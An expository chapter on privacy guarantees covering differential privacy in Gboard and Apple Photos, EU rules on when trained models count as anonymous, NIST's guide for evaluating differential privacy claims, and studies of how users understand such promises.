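Gboard's data-oriented protection varied by model. Google trained only two of the models in the 2023 paper with secure aggregation, which hides each phone's update from the server. For the others, users had to trust Google to add the noise and not to examine the updates first.

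Apple combined the two kinds of guarantee in its Photos app. According to *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* (2023), Apple wanted to learn which kinds of pictures people take at which places, so that the app could choose better cover images for albums of memories. Each participating phone picks one combination of place and subject, writes it as a long list of 0s with a single 1, and flips some of the entries at random. Secure aggregation then lets Apple see only the total over many phones. One phone's noise would be too weak to protect it alone, but the combined noise gives ε = 1 with δ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The method suits a popularity count, which needs far less detail than a language model.

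A second Photos feature protects the queries a phone sends to Apple's server. When the phone finds what may be a landmark in a picture, it turns that part of the picture into a list of numbers, encrypts the list and asks the server for similar entries. The server uses homomorphic encryption to compare the list with its database without seeing the picture. The phone does reveal which part of the database to search, so it mixes in fake queries, and a relay hides its internet address. Apple reports differential privacy with ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for what the pattern of queries reveals. Comparing short lists of numbers takes little enough computation to do for millions of users, unlike generating text word by word under encryption.

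Users cannot confirm any of these figures from their own phones. If a programming error had weakened the noise, as Fu and Wang found had happened in two published systems, Gboard would suggest much the same words and Photos would choose much the same covers. Only someone with access to the code or the training run, for example to plant canaries, could find the mistake.

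## How regulators and users read the promises

Phone owners and patients cannot check a privacy guarantee themselves, so they rely on authorities that can demand evidence from a company and on the company's own description of its protections. In the EU the central question is whether information is anonymous, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous information. If the three hospitals could show that their patient table or their model was anonymous, they could share it freely, and patients could no longer use the GDPR to demand its deletion.

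### The test for anonymous data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the law, deciding whether a person is identifiable requires considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the holder of the data or by anyone else. Relevant factors include the cost, the time needed and the available technology.

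Under this test, whether a table counts as personal data depends partly on who may read it and what they know. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities proposed applying the test by asking three questions: can a reader single out one person's record, link it to other records, or infer something about the person? The hospital's 4-anonymous table fails the third question, because a reader can still infer the neighbour's diagnosis. If a table fails any of the questions, its holder must thoroughly examine the risk of identification, but the table is not automatically personal data.

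### When a model counts as anonymous

A trained model has no rows to single out. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked how the anonymity test applies to models, noting that national authorities had no common position. The European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, answered that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous, because details from the training data may remain "absorbed" in its weights. Some models clearly fail the test, such as one adapted to imitate a particular person's voice.

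Any other model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely when people use reasonable means:

1. Someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

Both likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person whose data was used in training. The first concerns whoever holds the weights, and the second concerns the outside doctor. Filtering the model's answers can reduce the second but may do nothing about the first.

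The EDPB expects stricter testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only employees can use. The hospitals' model might therefore pass the assessment while it stays on their computers and fail once they publish the same weights. The assessment must also account for unintended disclosure, so the hospitals cannot assume that nobody will steal the model.

To judge a claim of anonymity, authorities look at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether the training limited overfitting, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy (DP). They also review code audits, attack tests and records of who ran the tests and how. No single one of these is sufficient. The EDPB warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only, and the stronger membership attacks that followed the early ones support this. The developer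 must supply the evidence, and if the documents do not convince an authority, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

Suppose the hospitals had trained their model unlawfully. If the model still contained personal data, another clinic would have to check its origins before using it. If the hospitals had made it anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not make that operation unlawful. So developers with training data of doubtful legality have a strong reason to claim anonymity. Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of the digital rights network EDRi warned in Euronews (2024) that the wide discretion left to national authorities could lead to inconsistent enforcement.

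### The legal test and the DP bound

The legal test limits how likely a realistic attack is to succeed, whereas differential privacy (DP) limits how much one person's data can change the outcome of any attack. Both require judgement, because the legal test sets no numerical limit and somebody still has to decide whether the limit DP provides is strict enough.

Suppose each of the hospitals' 10,000 patients has a random six-digit number in their notes, and an attacker guesses once per patient. With a negligible δ, the extraction bound by Che and colleagues limits the expected number of exposed patients to about 0.07 at ε = 2 and about 30 at ε = 8. An authority would have to decide whether 30 in 10,000 is insignificant.

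At ε = 2, the same bound barely limits how well an attacker can guess a yes-or-no diagnosis, so the hospitals could not rely on the guarantee alone to meet the legal test. They would need either a smaller ε or convincing attack tests alongside the guarantee. An attacker could guess some diagnoses correctly without the model, so the legal test makes sense only if it concerns how much the model improves those guesses.

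DP is stricter than the law in one respect, because it holds against any adversary, whereas the law disregards attacks that would take disproportionate effort. A model trained without DP can therefore be legally anonymous if realistic attacks on it fail.

A model trained with DP can also fail the legal test because its guarantee may cover only one text sequence or one hospital visit. The law protects all information about a person, including any in other patients' files.

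### Whether a language model stores personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. Such a model holds fragments of words and mathematical relationships between them, and in the authority's view no single fragment carries information about a person. The authority concluded that storing a model is not processing personal data, although the training must still be lawful. It also concluded that people can assert their rights over a service's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself.

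Five months later, the EDPB took the opposite view of encoding, holding that information can relate to a person even when a machine-readable format hides the connection, if software can recover it. The extraction experiments support this. Researchers have recovered email addresses, phone numbers and most of a novel from commercial chatbots, so weights can preserve long passages without storing them as text. The fragment argument would also imply that ordinary text contains no personal data, because a single letter identifies nobody, even though a sequence of letters can spell a name and a diagnosis.

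A Munich court reached a similar conclusion in a copyright case in November 2025. It held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics that simple prompts could reproduce, and that this counted as copying. The judgment does not settle the question for personal data. Models often fail to reproduce text that appeared only once in their training data, so it would also be wrong to claim that every model stores everybody's data. This favours judging each model separately, as the EDPB does.

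### Anonymous for whom

In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on comments that the Single Resolution Board, the agency that deals with failing banks, had sent to a consultancy with names replaced by codes. The court held that such data can be anonymous for a recipient that has no reasonable way of finding out who the people are, while remaining personal for the sender. The agency still had to inform the commenters of who would receive their comments, because the data were personal for the agency when it collected them.

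The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July and open for comment until 30 October, apply this approach to datasets. In one example, a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute could identify the patients. A company that processes data on a hospital's behalf, however, has to assess them from the hospital's position. The cloud operator in the running example works on the hospitals' instructions, so on this reading the encrypted records are personal data in its hands even if it cannot decrypt them. Encryption protects the patients from the operator, but the GDPR still applies to both the operator and the hospitals.

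The EDPB lists possible adversaries well beyond the intended recipients, including rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. Not all of them matter in every case. The draft also limits some common defences:

- A holder should be cautious about arguing that nobody has a motive to identify people, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.
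- A legal ban on identification counts, unless there is evidence that people are likely to ignore it.
- A contractual ban can only support technical measures, since the parties can change or disregard it.
- If anonymisation fails for some people in a table, the holder must treat the whole table as personal data unless it handles the parts separately.

The draft keeps revised versions of the three 2014 questions. The law firm Freshfields, in *Anonymous or not?* (2026), describes an inference example similar to the payroll case: a published salary total for six engineers, combined with an internal report on five of them, reveals what the sixth earns.

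An inference counts against anonymity only if it depends on the data in question and could not come from general knowledge or data about the wider population. This resembles the DP comparison between training with and without a person's record, and it excludes cases like the smoker whose insurance premium rises because of a study. Another law firm, Stephenson Harwood, notes in *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) that inferences drawn by prompting a model can also count against anonymity. The guidance on datasets therefore now partly overlaps with the opinion on models.

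Anonymous data can also become personal again. The EDPB expects identification to become easier as technology improves and more information becomes available. A DP bound keeps the same ε, but an attacker who learns more from other sources starts from a better guess, so their chance of success can still rise.

The draft gives little technical direction. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on it, notes that it has no guidance on when to use k-anonymity or DP. Some data are hard to assess under any method. Chatzitheodorou, in *It's all 'relative'*, observes that even if a genetic dataset is kept from a person's relatives, someone could still use the relatives' DNA to identify that person.

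On the same day the authorities adopted another draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Its recommendations concern the data, and are to filter out certain categories and websites before collection and to remove or replace personal details afterwards where feasible.

### Enforcement and the dispute over the law

A case about Google's search records has tested how firmly the EDPB holds to its limits on contracts. The EU's competition rules for large platforms require Google to anonymise search data and share it with rival search engines. In May, Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, sent the European Commission the authorities' comments on how to do this. The comments stress that the proposed measures suit this legal setting and might not be enough elsewhere. They also note that the duty to anonymise covers only the person who typed the search,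 so the GDPR still protects anyone else whose details appear in the data.

In *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, Rijo (2026) reports that the authorities accepted an arrangement that relies partly on contracts, even though they regarded the click data as highly unique. A lawyer told Rijo that this conflicts with the authorities' own guidance.

Authorities punish false claims about data. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA seven million euros for wrongly treating data as anonymous. The fine shows that the regulator rejected the claim that the data was anonymous, but it doesn't show that anyone had identified a patient.

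Legislators may still change the definition of personal data, which all of this depends on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It would have added to the GDPR that information is not necessarily personal for one holder just because somebody else could identify the person. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected. Wiewiórowski said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

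The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, announced its position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the governments want to keep the existing definition, add rules on replacing names with codes and allow the use of sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), criticises this position for opening personal data to AI training. Final negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned in *Digitaler Omnibus*. The EDPB opinion and the court's ruling therefore remain the main guides for a developer.

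### How NIST evaluates a DP claim

The US standards agency, NIST, wants buyers to be able to judge vendors' privacy claims. Its news item on the final version of its guide gives the hypothetical example of a software vendor who promises that identifying anyone in a database will be impossible. The guide, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025, Special Publication 800-226), arranges the considerations for evaluating a guarantee as a pyramid in which each level depends on those below it.

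The top level covers ε and the privacy unit, which a reader has to consider together. The middle level covers the algorithm, the correctness of the program and the usefulness of its results. The bottom level covers the conditions under which the data were collected and stored, including who must be trusted. A small ε gives little protection if the program samples its noise incorrectly or an intruder can copy the raw records.

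Suppose a vendor tells the hospitals that its training service is "differentially private with ε = 1". They could test the claim with four questions:

1. Does ε = 1 cover one visit or everything a patient contributed?
2. Is δ far smaller than one divided by the number of patients?
3. Who adds the noise, and so sees the exact records?
4. Who has checked the program for errors such as the flawed noise that Fu and Wang found?

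The EU's test would also require the hospitals to assess what a realistic attacker could find out about each patient. NIST's approach shows whether the mathematical guarantee is meaningful and sound, but it does not determine whether the result is legally anonymous.

### What people think DP promises

Few patients will ask such questions, so their expectations depend on the description they read. In *"I need a better description"*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) surveyed 2,424 people about sharing personal information with an organisation that used DP, which they described in terms based on those published by companies, journalists and researchers. Respondents cared about the kinds of leak that DP can prevent and were more willing to share when those leaks became less likely, but the descriptions set their expectations haphazardly. A reader might expect protection from hackers or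 the organisation's own staff, which is correct if phones add noise before sending the data and wrong if the organisation collects exact data and adds noise to the results.

People can tell whether a guarantee protects their data from the company collecting it or only from people who see the results, if a description explains the consequences. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments about a health app. Some participants read how local or central DP works, and others read what each one implies, such as whether the company could still see their data. Those who read the implications understood the techniques better. They were also more willing to share under local DP than under central DP, which suggests that they understood the difference in protection.

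*Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024) found that explaining only how differential privacy works did not give people accurate expectations. A nutrition-style label listing the consequences worked better, and adding a short account of the process increased trust. That increase is useful only if the label is true, since respondents cannot check whether the company really adds the noise.

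Companies also tend to leave out ε, although it determines how strong the protection is. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested ways of explaining ε to 963 people. The most successful explanations gave odds, stating how many of 100 possible results would lead an observer to believe something about you if you took part, and how many would if you did not. For the coin-flipping survey on drug use, a similar explanation could say that 75 of 100 people who have used drugs would answer "yes", compared with 25 of 100 who have not. Respondents given odds understood the risk better than those given sample outputs or a description without ε, and they became less willing to share their data as the protection weakened.

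People may also not realise that secure computation lets organisations analyse data together without showing them to each other. In *Comprehension from Chaos*, Kacsmar, Duddu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 22 people about four situations, such as measuring whether an advertisement led to a purchase. Participants struggled with abstract definitions but understood the concrete cases without an explanation of the cryptography. Private computation made them more willing to accept data sharing, though the purpose of the analysis mattered more. Participants wanted descriptions to state that purpose and make clear that the organisations would not see each other's data.

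The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and all four DP studies asked respondents about situations described to them, not services they had used. The findings support having the hospitals tell patients separately who can read their records, what the finished model might reveal and what doctors will use it for.
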